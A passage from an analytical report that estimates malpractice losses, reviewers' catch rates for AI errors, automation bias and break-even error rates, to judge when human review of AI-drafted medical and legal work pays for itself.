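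Premiums don't cover the deductible, which is the part of each claim that the professional pays. If the lawyer has one claim every ten years and a $5,000 deductible, she pays another $1.67 a matter, which lowers her multiple to 4.7. At large firms the part they pay themselves, called the retention, can be most of the loss. According to Baker and Swedloff, the Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society, a mutual insurer of larger US law firms, charges each member the same price per lawyer for a given combination of retention and limit, so a member's premium is of little use without its retention. Estimates from claims and from premiums both leave out the hours a professional spends on her own defense and the clients she loses.

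Claims data understate the largest losses because policy limits restrict payouts. *Policy Limits, Payouts, and Blood Money* (Silver, Hyman and colleagues, 2015) reports that limits in Texas medical cases often capped what patients recovered, and that physicians rarely paid anything themselves. When a patient with a $3 million loss settles for a physician's $1 million limit, the claim is recorded as $1 million, which is close to the full private loss but only a third of the total loss.

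Professionals without insurance do not appear in insurers' data. More than 40% of solo lawyers in some US states have none, according to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The Politics of Lawyer Regulation*, and their clients often cannot find a lawyer to bring a malpractice case because there may be no money to collect. In Illinois, 87% of lawyers in private practice were insured, according to the *2024 Annual Report Highlights* of the ARDC, which registers and disciplines the state's lawyers. Dividing insurers' claims by all lawyers in private practice, insured or not, would understate claim frequency by 13% if both groups make mistakes equally often.

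The National Practitioner Data Bank, a US government record of malpractice payments, covers only payments made for a named practitioner. Bettis, Tran and colleagues (2026) note in *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events* that a hospital that settles only in its own name creates no record. The share of US physicians in private practice fell from 60% in 2012 to 42% in 2024, so recorded payments could have fallen even if the number of errors did not change.

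Claims figures are out of date because payment often comes years after the mistake. In the data that Bettis and colleagues studied, which cover mistakes such as operating on the wrong body part, the median payment report came three years after the mistake, and one in twenty came more than eight years after. White, the president of a malpractice insurer, writes in *Fewer Physicians Report Being Sued but Medical Malpractice Claim Severity Keeps Rising* that such insurers can need three to five years to learn whether they charged enough for a policy year. He estimates that the cost of medical claims grows by about 4.5% a year. At that rate, if a claim arising from today's work takes five years to close, the average in the study by Studdert and colleagues, it will cost about 25% more than one that closes today.

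Insurers cut prices when they compete for business and raise them after losses, so an estimate that combines a premium and a loss ratio from different years can be too high or too low. If the lawyer's premium drops from $6,000 to $4,800 while claims stay the same, the loss ratio rises from 60% to 75%, and the estimate from premiums is still $12. Combining the new premium with the old ratio would give $9.60. Loss ratios in small markets also vary from year to year, and Missouri's for legal malpractice insurance was 83% in 2020 and 21% in 2022. With the lawyer's premium, those two ratios give multiples of 4 and 13, so it is better to use an average over many years, which was about 49% in Missouri for 2014 to 2023.

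It is also unsafe to estimate claims by subtracting an insurer's expenses and a normal profit from the premium, because an insurer that expects investment returns can charge less than its claims and expenses will cost. The MPL Association's *Year-End Sector Report* (2026) shows that claims and expenses in US medical liability insurance came to 107.4% of premium in 2025, the twelfth straight year of underwriting losses. Milliman's *MPL Insurance Industry Update* (2026) shows that investment returns offset the worsening underwriting result.

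### Claims from reviewed human work

Today's claims come from work that people largely did themselves and that somebody often reviewed. A firm considering whether to stop reviewing therefore needs to estimate the losses that review prevents, as well as those that still occur. If a reviewer catches 90% of errors, the lawyer's $12 of insured loss per matter would be $120 without review. A $50 review would then prevent $108 of insured loss per matter. Treating the $12 as the cost of unreviewed work would lead a firm to conclude, wrongly, that the review wastes $38.

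The errors that reach insurers may also differ from those that reviewers stop. A reviewer probably catches a tenfold overdose more often than a subtle misjudgment, so stopping review would let through more glaring errors. Some of these would do more harm than the errors in today's claims, while others would be obvious enough for the client to notice in time. Glaring errors might also be easier to sue over. Bettis and colleagues point out that when a surgeon leaves an instrument inside a patient, the patient can often prove fault from the record without much expert analysis, which makes the claim cheaper to bring. The same could be true of an invented court case in an unreviewed brief.

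Insurers' averages also mix reviewed and unreviewed work. Suppose that half of the matters behind the $12 average had a review that caught 70% of errors, the other half had none, and the drafts were equally good in both. The reviewed matters would then cost about $5.50 each and the unreviewed ones about $18.50. The multiple for the reviewed matters would be 10 instead of 5.2, but stopping review would multiply their losses by only 3.3. In this example, the average overstates the value of review to the insurer and the firm.

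Actuaries routinely adjust old claims for inflation and for changes in the law and the mix of customers before they price a future year. To adjust for removing review, they would need claims from unreviewed AI work, and few of those can have closed yet. If such claims take as long as the surgical ones, half of the payments for mistakes made in 2026 will appear only after 2029. A firm that has to decide sooner must estimate k from the error rate of its AI system and the share of errors its reviewers catch.

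## How many errors a reviewer catches

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to give professionals AI output with known errors and count how many they miss. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a trial of this kind that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and edited the replies before sending them. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. On average the physicians missed two-thirds of these, a catch rate of about 0.33, and only one physician fixed all four. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Three-quarters of the physicians called the drafts safe to use.

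A second study gives almost the same figure, although its main result is that physicians became more accurate with AI help. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the paper's counts imply that the system was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and that the physicians ended up right in only 31 of those, or 34%. In 44 of the 92, they started out wrong and ended up wrong every time. In the other 48, they started out right but switched to a wrong answer 17 times.

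The same counts show the harm false alarms can do. Accepting the system's answer every time would have given 87.5% accuracy, about five points more than the physicians achieved with its help. They avoided 31 of its errors but were wrong on 67 questions that it had answered correctly. A physician who has already committed to an answer may defend it more stubbornly than someone reading a draft, so ordinary review probably changes fewer correct answers to wrong ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians working with AI also did not clearly beat AI alone.

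Physicians trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians made the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the group given errors got about 62% of the other three right. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The rest never saw the errors, so 62% overstates the catch rate.

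In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, experts judged whether the share of tumor cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. The 560 include all the assessments in which the advice was right, so 7% is not the share of AI errors that the experts missed. Time pressure did not change how often these reversals happened, but it made the resulting errors larger.

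There seem to be no comparable trials of practicing lawyers or accountants. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomized study in which about 100 law students worked on legal tasks, including revising a memo, but nobody planted errors for them to find. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) gave some of 1,559 Pakistani judges an AI assistant and found that appeals fell slightly where more judges had both the assistant and training in its use. Appeals are a rough measure of errors, since a party has to notice an error and think it worth appealing. Holmstrom and Peters have proposed two experiments on auditors in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?* In the survey behind Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, 26% of executives said AI errors had reached their board or outside audiences, but we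 can't calculate a catch rate without knowing how many errors reviewers stopped.

Any catch rate for contracts or tax returns is therefore a guess based on medical studies. The true rate could be higher, because a lawyer can look up a case and a tax preparer can compare a return with the client's documents, while the physicians mostly had to rely on what they knew. Still, a rate of 0.7 assumes a reviewer who catches errors about twice as often as those in the first two studies.

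### Automation bias and rare errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment that isolates this bias. More than 1,300 teachers saw an unfairly harsh grade, and they were less likely to correct the grade when they believed an AI system had given it.

Wrong suggestions can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy once a system has earned their trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among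 the most experienced.

Reviewers miss some errors through carelessness, but they can also check the evidence and be misled by it. In the dermatology study, physicians had to judge whether each source supported the AI system's answer. When they were right and the system was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no source seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. Citations help reviewers accept correct answers, but a firm that asks its AI system for them may make the remaining errors harder to catch.

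Rare errors are harder to spot partly because reviewers with other work to do look most carefully where they expect errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who trace overreliance on automation to how people divide attention among competing tasks. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) found that law students who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had encountered none. If people learn to check by encountering errors, they will have fewer chances to learn when they use a more reliable system.

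As errors become rarer, a larger share of a reviewer's doubts also turn out to be false alarms. Suppose something looks wrong to her in 70% of faulty outputs and 5% of correct ones. If one output in five is faulty, 78% of her doubts are justified, but if one in 200 is faulty, fewer than 7% are. After a few weeks of investigating false alarms, she will sensibly start to ignore her milder doubts and will miss some real errors as a result.

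Errors were far more common than that in all of the trials. Four in 18 of the message drafts were faulty, as were half of the recommendations given to the misled group in Pakistan and one in eight of the dermatology answers. In real work, reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors where errors are rarer, although they might also be more careful with a real patient or client than in a simulation.

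### Whether to check at all

A reviewer may also decide that checking is not worth her time. In a model by Huang and colleagues, a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it with checks, or delegate it without checks. If she checks and finds an error, she redoes the task by hand. Her payoff changes linearly with the share of work she delegates, so she does best by delegating either nothing or everything, which is why her choice can flip abruptly.

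Better AI can make the finished work worse, as the paper's illustrative values show. A worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand, and a right answer is worth 14 points more to her than a wrong one. Suppose she cannot spot AI errors at all, and doing a task by hand takes effort worth 2 points. If the AI is right 55% of the time, she would lose 2.8 points per task to extra errors by delegating, which is more than the effort she would save, so she works by hand. If the AI is right 65% of the time, she would lose only 1.4 points, so she delegates everything unchecked, and the share of finished work that is right drops from 75% to 65%.

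A small difference in checking ability can have a similar effect. Under the same formulas, a quicker worker, whose effort is worth 1 point per task, does everything by hand until her checking ability reaches a threshold. Just above it, she delegates everything, checks hard enough to catch about 35% of the AI system's errors, and gets about 74% of tasks right instead of 75%. She is slightly better off because she saves effort, but her employer, who cares more about errors and less about her effort, is slightly worse off. Well above the threshold, better checking improves the work for both.

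Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. Working without AI, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases. With AI, the clinician matched them in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The AI system alone matched them in 14. The implied catch rate is 9%, but it rests on the one-case difference between the clinician with AI and the AI alone, and one more correct reading with AI would have doubled it.

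### The cost of keeping reviewers attentive

Employers usually cannot see how carefully somebody reads, so they reward results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that rewarding results becomes more expensive as AI improves, according to Knowledge at Wharton. When the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything gets nearly the same results as one who reads every line.

Suppose a proper check costs the reviewer $50 of effort and catches 70% of errors, and the firm pays her a bonus for each output that proves correct. If the AI system's error rate is p, checking raises her chance of the bonus by 0.7p, so the bonus must be at least $50 / (0.7p) to make checking worthwhile. That is about $1,400 at an error rate of 5% and $71,000 at 0.1%, and the firm pays it almost every time because almost every output is correct. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and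 Li (2026) prove that the payment grows in proportion to 1/p under any scheme in which pay is linear in accuracy. More elaborate schemes that reward only accuracy can at best slow this growth.

If these bonuses were the only way to get a real check, review would pay only while 0.7pL exceeded 50 / (0.7p), where p is the error rate and L is the loss per error. For a $10,000 error, the error rate would have to exceed roughly 10%, compared with 0.71% if $50 buys a real check. But the model leaves out fines. A physician or lawyer who signs bad work can be sued or lose her license, which works like a fine and costs the firm no bonus. That risk motivates her only if she expects somebody to trace the error back to her.

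Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant errors and pay the reviewer for catching them. If the firm plants an error in 5% of tasks and pays about $1,400 for each one caught, a reviewer who checks properly earns an average of $50 a task, however rare the real errors are. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the firm has to remove any that she misses before the work goes out.

None of the medical trials varied the error rate or the pay, so they cannot show whether reviewers' attention fades as AI improves. The closest test is a separate experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which 181 recruiters judged 44 job applications. According to Ethan Mollick, whose account Collins (2024) quotes and re-examines in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with high-quality AI grew careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI. On pay, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports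 that a redesigned payment scheme significantly reduced overreliance on AI among 180 participants.

The message-drafting trial fits the Wharton argument less well. More than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, so a small incentive should have been enough to keep the physicians attentive, yet they missed two-thirds of the errors. This may be because they had no money or patients at stake. The model by Huang and colleagues could account for the one physician who caught all four errors, since it allows for large differences in checking ability, but the trial is too small to separate ability from effort. Neither theory explains the dermatologists who examined a source and were persuaded by it, because both assume that a worker who tries harder catches more errors.

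### Removing one of two readings

The best evidence on cutting review comes from breast cancer screening, where two radiologists traditionally read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the MASAI trial in Sweden used an AI system to score each mammogram for risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and to mark suspicious areas for them. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected.

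Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. They did so because finding more cancers at screening does not prove that fewer are missed. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or standard double reading. HealthDay (2026) gives the interval cancer rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 73.8% with double reading and higher with AI. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates.

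ecancer presents the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. It amounts to about 11 cancers, roughly 82 against 93, and the trial's design was to show that the AI-supported method was not meaningfully worse. On that question the result is strong. It supports dropping the second reading for low-risk mammograms when AI sorts them and helps the remaining reader. It does not support dropping both readings, because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

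### What a weak review is worth

In the table, each check is assumed to cost $50, and fixing the errors it catches is assumed to cost nothing. The last two columns are for 1,000 tasks with an error rate of 1% and a loss of $10,000 per error.

| Catch rate | Break-even rate, $10,000 error | Break-even rate, $1 million error | Errors that get through | Review plus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 180 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 | $60,000 |
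| 0.7 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 14,000 | 3 | $80,000 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 6,000 | 7 | $120,000 |
| No review | – | – | 10 | $100,000 |

At a catch rate of 0.3, about what the physicians achieved, the break-even error rate is three times as high as at 0.9. A firm whose reviewers catch 30% of errors would save $20,000 by dropping review. But it would save $60,000 by raising the catch rate to 0.9 at the same price, and a review that good would be better than no review at any price up to $90 a task. A low catch rate therefore means that the firm's present review is poor value, but whether the firm should drop review altogether depends on what a better one would cost.

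A firm can improve review with little effort by steering AI toward work that is easy to check, as the training did for the Pakistani judges, who used the assistant more for improving text and less for open-ended legal questions. It can also have software do part of the checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and had AI models look for them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, well above the physicians' rate on their own material, but its overall score implies that about six in ten of its alarms were false. The proportion of false alarms would be higher in ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors.

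Citation-checking software that flags too much may still save a lawyer time, because she can dismiss a false alarm by opening the case. Missed errors are a bigger concern. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, reports that citation checkers reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misdescribed rulings. A lawyer who uses such a checker would do better to spend her time reading what the cited cases held.

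## Medical work: claims, uncompensated harm and the error rates they imply

Few US physicians face a malpractice claim in any one year. In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, 1.8% of physicians had faced one in the previous 12 months, down from 2.3% in 2016 (Hardiman, 2026, *Medical liability claim frequency among U.S. physicians*). White, of The Doctors Company, one of the country's largest malpractice insurers, gives a claim frequency of about 4.6% for 2025.

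The two figures count different things. The survey asked physicians how many claims patients had filed against them, and Hardiman uses "claims filed" and "sued" interchangeably. A physician who takes "claim" to mean a lawsuit may leave out a letter demanding money, but her insurer opens a file for it. An insurer can also count two claims against the same physician, who counts only once in the survey's percentage. Excluding claims without lawsuits wouldn't close the gap. About 63% of the claims that closed in Washington State between 2020 and 2024 involved a lawsuit, and 63% of 4.6% is 2.9%, still well above 1.8%. White doesn't define a claim, and the physicians his company insures may not be typical of physicians nationally.

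The two measures also differed in the past. For 1991 to 2005, White gives an average of roughly 17% a year, while Hardiman cites a study that found 7.4%. Both measures have since fallen by about three-quarters, so the gap probably comes from how each one counts rather than from any recent change. The survey is better for comparing specialties, but the insurer's figure is better for estimating costs because a demand that never reaches court can still cost money.

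### Claims and premiums by specialty

Over their careers, 38.2% of radiologists have faced a claim, compared with only 9.2% of psychiatrists. The first two columns below come from Hardiman's combined 2022 and 2024 surveys. The last column is the total indemnity and defense costs that the Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner recorded for each specialty, divided by that specialty's number of closed claims, both paid and unpaid.

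| Specialty | Claim in previous year | Claim ever | Washington cost per closed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetrics and gynecology | 4.6% | 59.6% | $747,000 |
| General surgery | 5.9% | 53.1% | $268,000 |
| Radiology | 3.9% | 38.2% | $692,000 |
| General internal medicine | 0.6% | 27.5% | $710,000 |
| Family medicine | 0.9% | 27.3% | $350,000 |
| Psychiatry | 0.5% | 9.2% | – |

General surgeons face claims most often, but those claims cost the least of any in the table. Claims against internists are rare and cost about as much as claims against radiologists. The one-year figures are imprecise for small specialties because they rest on few people. The survey had 243 radiologists, so 3.9% is nine or ten of them.

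Premiums differ by specialty too, and even more by place. The State of Indiana (2025) lists median yearly rates of $5,342 for psychiatry, $7,055 for general practice without surgery and $9,990 for therapeutic radiology (treating cancer with radiation, not reading scans). Indiana keeps these rates low by capping damages and running a state fund that pays the upper part of large awards. Henry, in *For 7th straight year, medical liability insurance premiums climb*, gives 2025 list prices in Florida of $59,736 for internists and $243,988 for both obstetricians and general surgeons. The Florida list price for internists is more than eight times the Indiana rate for general practice, but Florida internists are very unlikely to make eight times as many mistakes.

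### What a claim costs

In Washington, the average payment to a claimant was $777,650, and the average cost of defending a claim was $87,338. Payments and defense costs together averaged about $451,000 per closed claim, including claims that paid nothing. One claim in ten ended in a payment of $1 million or more, and those claims accounted for 77% of the money paid. In 2024 the median payment was $350,000 and the mean was $956,032.

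The Missouri Department of Commerce & Insurance's *Medical Professional Liability Insurance Report* (2023) covers 267 cases against at least one physician that closed in 2023. Of these, 157 ended in an indemnity payment, averaging $974,307. Expenses, mostly for defense, averaged $206,942 in the paid cases and $44,505 in the unpaid ones. Including expenses, the average cost across all 267 cases was about $713,000, compared with about $499,000 for a Washington claim against a physician. Part of the gap arises because Missouri's regulator adds together everything one patient receives from all defendants, while Washington's counts each defendant separately. But Missouri's own average was only $464,000 two years earlier. Six cases above $4 million account for almost half of the 2023 indemnity, so one year in one state is a weak basis for an estimate.

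Defending a claim is expensive even where claims are rare. The MPL Association puts the average cost at $47,914 across all specialties and $67,144 in psychiatry, the second most expensive specialty to defend.

The same specialty can also cost insurers very different amounts in two states. In Missouri, 85 claims against radiologists closed between 2021 and 2023, with $7.8 million of indemnity recorded on their behalf, an average of $92,000 a claim. The Washington average, also counted by defendant, is $593,000. In 2023, Missouri limited damages for pain and other non-economic harm to $457,749 for most injuries and $801,061 for catastrophic ones, while Washington has no such limit. With so few claims, chance could account for much of the remaining difference. Either way, a private loss per error from one state does not apply to another, although a missed tumor does a patient the same harm in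 both.

### Harm that never becomes a claim

Most patients injured by negligent care never file a claim. The best evidence is still the Harvard Medical Practice Study of New York hospitals in 1984. Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991) reported in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* that medical care injured patients in 3.7% of hospital stays. Negligence caused a little over a quarter of those injuries, or about one injury per hundred stays. When Localio and colleagues matched the same records with claims, they found that about 1.5% of the negligent injuries had led to a claim.

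*Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000), a successor to the New York study, had similar results. It linked claims to 14,700 hospital records from 1992 and found that 97% of patients with negligent injuries had not sued. Only 18 patients in the sample had filed claims, and reviewers saw no negligence in 14 of those cases. The 3% who did sue are therefore about four people, too few for the difference from New York's 1.5% to mean much.

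The patients who did not sue were more likely to be poor, to be 75 or older, or to have public insurance. This is partly because US malpractice lawyers usually take a share of the award instead of a fee, so they need awards large enough to cover their costs. For Washington claims with payments of $200,000 or less, the average payment was $64,842, and insurers who defended such claims spent an average of $60,048 on the defense. If the claimant's costs are similar, little or nothing would be left for the patient. Damages also depend heavily on lost earnings and years of future care, so older patients' injuries bring smaller awards. The average Washington payment was $2.5 million for a newborn and $365,000 for a patient in her eighties. A clinic that treats mostly retired people therefore loses less money per error than one that delivers babies, even where the errors are equally harmful.

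Even filed claims measure harm imperfectly. In the 2006 review of closed claims by Studdert, Mello and colleagues, insurers paid 73% of the claims in which an error had injured the patient, so more than a quarter of those patients received nothing. Insurers also paid 28% of the claims without an error. Those payments averaged $313,205, compared with $521,560 for claims with an error. For every dollar claimants received in compensation, 54 cents went to administration and lawyers on both sides.

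Newer counts show that hospital care still injures many patients. Bates, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care*, reviewed 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018 and found a preventable injury in 6.8% of them and a serious, life-threatening or fatal one in 1.0%. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (2022), in *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, found that a quarter of Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 had been harmed in hospital, and judged 43% of the harm preventable. Not all preventable harm is negligent, and reviewers now look for smaller injuries than they did in 1984, so these figures don't show that hospitals have become more dangerous. But claims have become much rarer since the 1990s, and these counts don't suggest that serious preventable injuries have fallen as much.

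Deaths are the most disputed part of the count. *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (Rodwin et al., 2020) estimated about 22,000 preventable deaths a year in US hospitals, less than a tenth of a widely quoted 2016 estimate of 250,000 deaths from medical error. It also estimated that only about 7,000 of the 22,000 patients would otherwise have lived more than three months.

### Putting a price on the harm

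Comparing injuries with review costs requires putting both in dollars. US agencies do this with the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. The Department of Transportation set this value at $13.2 million for 2023. That is equivalent to 100,000 people each paying $132 to lower their own risk by 1 in 100,000, which together would prevent one expected death. The department values other injuries as fractions of it: 0.3% for a minor injury, 4.7% for a moderate one, 10.5% (about $1.39 million) for a serious one and 26.6% for a severe one. Unlike a court award, the value isn't lower for older or poorer victims.

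The total loss from an error is the harm to the patient plus the cost of disputing it. Indemnity adds nothing to this total because it only moves part of the patient's loss to the insurer. The calculations below leave out defense costs, which are tiny compared with the harm to patients because so few injuries lead to a claim.

### Break-even rates for three tasks

An AI system might write the note for an office visit from a recording, renew a routine prescription, or read a scan. In each case, a physician can check the result before it takes effect.

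*Review time.* *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade at an Academic Medical Center* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) found a median note length of 642 words in 2018. Adults read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute (Brysbaert, 2019, *How many words do we read per minute?*), so reading a note once takes 2.7 minutes and costs $6.75 at an assumed $150 an hour. Reviewing a renewal, assumed to take two minutes, costs $5 at the same rate. For scans, *Workload of Radiologists in United States in 2006–2007 and Trends Since 1991–1992* (Bhargavan, Kaye and colleagues, 2009) counted 14,900 procedures a year for each full-time radiologist. Over a 2,000-hour year, that is eight minutes per procedure, or $34 at an assumed $250 an hour. Checking a scan properly means reading it again, so the check saves no time compared with the first reading.

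*Serious injuries.* Many material errors do only a little harm, such as an extra appointment or a week of avoidable pain. We assume an uncaught material error causes a serious injury 1% of the time in a visit note, 2% in a renewal and 5% in a scan reading, though nobody has measured these shares. We count smaller harms as zero, so the estimated total loss is too low.

This report assumes that 2% of serious injuries lead to a claim, a rate between the New York and Utah–Colorado figures. A claim costs $350,000 for the first two tasks, the Washington average for family medicine, and $692,000 for the scan, the Washington average for radiology.

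The losses are then:

Private loss per error = share causing serious injury × chance of a claim × cost per claim

Total loss per error = share causing serious injury × value of a serious injury

For the visit note, the private loss is 0.01 × 0.02 × $350,000, or $70. If the physician catches 70% of errors and fixing them costs nothing, the break-even error rate is 6.75 / (0.7 × 70), or about 14%. The total loss is 0.01 × $1.39 million, or $13,900, so the break-even rate based on total loss is 6.75 / (0.7 × 13,900), or about 1 in 1,400.

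| | Visit note | Prescription renewal | Scan reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review cost | $6.75 | $5 | $34 |
| Material errors causing serious injury | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Private loss per error | $70 | $140 | $692 |
| Break-even rate, private loss | 1 in 7 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 14 |
| Total loss per error | $13,900 | $27,700 | $69,300 |
| Break-even rate, total loss | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 1,400 |

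A scan error does five times as much harm as a note error in this table, but a scan also costs five times as much to check, so the two tasks have the same break-even rate on total loss. The renewal has the strictest rate because it is so cheap to check.

A practice that considered only its insurance costs would stop reading its notes once fewer than about one in seven contained a material error. Hardly any physician would accept that error rate, because physicians care about their patients and can lose a license over an error that never costs an insurer anything. Claims also burden physicians in ways that insurance doesn't cover. Seabury and colleagues (2013) estimated that the average physician spends nearly 11% of a career with a claim open.

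### Checking the result against premiums

The assumed injury shares can be compared with how often patients actually claim. Physicians in a 2018 survey by the Physicians Foundation, a nonprofit, saw about 20 patients a day, or 4,000 visits over 200 clinic days. If 0.9% of family physicians face a claim in a year, there is roughly one claim per 440,000 visits. If there is one claim for every 50 serious injuries, and every claim follows a real serious injury, there is one serious injury per 8,900 visits. If 1% of material errors cause serious injury, about 1.1% of visits contain an uncaught material error, either in the note or in the care. The same steps for radiologists give one serious injury per 7,600 scans and an uncaught material error in about one scan in 380.

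Neither result is absurd, but the check is loose. If only 0.1% of material errors in family medicine caused serious injury, 11% of visits would have to contain a material error, which is hard to believe but not impossible. If 10% caused serious injury, the figure would be about one visit in 900. Using the insurer's higher claim frequency would multiply all of these error rates by about 2.5.

Premiums provide a second check that doesn't depend on the injury share. Washington's insurers spent 67.4% of premium on losses and defense over the 20 years to 2024. At Indiana's $7,055 rate and 4,000 visits, that share comes to $1.19 of insured loss per visit. By the earlier rule for premiums, a physician who stops spending $6.75 on reading each note comes out ahead unless her insured losses rise to more than 6.7 times their present level. At Florida's list price for internists, the insured loss is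 about $10 a visit and the limit is 1.7 times, so a private practice has a much stronger financial reason to read its notes in Florida than in Indiana. For scans, the survey's claim frequency and Washington's cost per claim give an insured loss of $1.81 a scan and a limit of about 20 times.

### Which assumption matters most

The largest uncertainty is the share of material errors that cause serious injury. The claims data can't rule out a share ten times higher or lower than the one used here, so the break-even error rate for a visit note, based on total loss, could be anywhere from 1 in 140 to 1 in 14,000. The private break-even rate varies by the same factor.

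The allowable error rate also depends on how severe the injury is. If the typical injury is moderate rather than serious, the rate for the note rises from 1 in 1,400 to about 1 in 640. If the injuries from misread scans were all deaths, as with cancers found too late to treat, the rate for the scan would fall from 1 in 1,400 to about 1 in 13,600. Some economists would value a death less if the patient had only months to live, as most of those in the estimate by Rodwin and colleagues did, but the official figure doesn't include that adjustment.

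The other inputs matter less. If reviewers catch about a third of errors, as physicians did with AI-drafted messages, the note's rate becomes 1 in 680. The Department of Health and Human Services' range for the value of life runs from about half its central figure to one and a half times it. Doubling the chance of a claim halves the private rates and doesn't affect the others. The estimate of that chance comes from hospital patients, but two of these three tasks mostly take place in offices, where an injured patient may find it even harder to trace what went wrong.

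The choice of whose loss to count changes the answer more than any of these, and measurement can't settle it. Counting total loss instead of private loss makes the tolerable error rate about 200 times lower for notes and renewals and 100 times lower for scans. These ratios don't depend on the uncertain injury share, which cancels out. Injured patients who never claim account for a factor of 50, and the rest arises because claims cost insurers less than the official value of the injury.

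The share of errors that cause serious injury differs so much within one task that using a single error rate for the whole task can be dangerous. Suppose one in 1,000 errors in renewing a cholesterol drug causes serious injury, compared with one in five for methotrexate. On total loss, the two-minute check breaks even at an error rate of about 1 in 190 for the cholesterol drug and 1 in 39,000 for methotrexate. An AI system that makes one material error in 1,000 renewals could therefore renew the cholesterol drug without review, but a physician or pharmacist should keep checking every methotrexate order.

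## Legal work: malpractice claims and the error rates they imply

No study seems to have matched lawyers' errors with the claims that followed, as researchers did for New York's hospitals. But insurers record what went wrong in each claim against a lawyer, and some regulators publish the results. The Missouri Department of Commerce & Insurance's *Legal Malpractice Report 2023* covers 1,377 claims that closed from 2014 to 2023. Insurers paid the claimant in 455 of them, or 33%. Those 455 claims cost an average of $164,478 in indemnity and $42,776 in expenses, mostly for defense.

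The department sorts nearly all of the claims by the main error the claimant alleged. The last column below shows the average indemnity plus expenses per closed claim of that type, counting both paid and unpaid claims.

| Main error alleged | Closed claims | Share paid | Average indemnity, paid claims | Cost per closed claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 226 | 43% | $132,000 | $66,000 |
| Misapplied or unknown law | 151 | 36% | $159,000 | $83,000 |
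| Planning or strategy | 138 | 33% | $290,000 | $122,000 |
| Inadequate investigation | 101 | 42% | $194,000 | $105,000 |
| Conflict of interest | 56 | 45% | $261,000 | $172,000 |
| Clerical error | 27 | 48% | $76,000 | $44,000 |

The deadline row combines three of the department's categories: getting the date wrong, failing to put it in the calendar, and failing to act on the calendar. Clerical errors account for 2% of claims and about 1% of indemnity. They surely make up a larger share of lawyers' mistakes than of claims, because a wrong name or figure is easy to spot and somebody often corrects it before it does harm.

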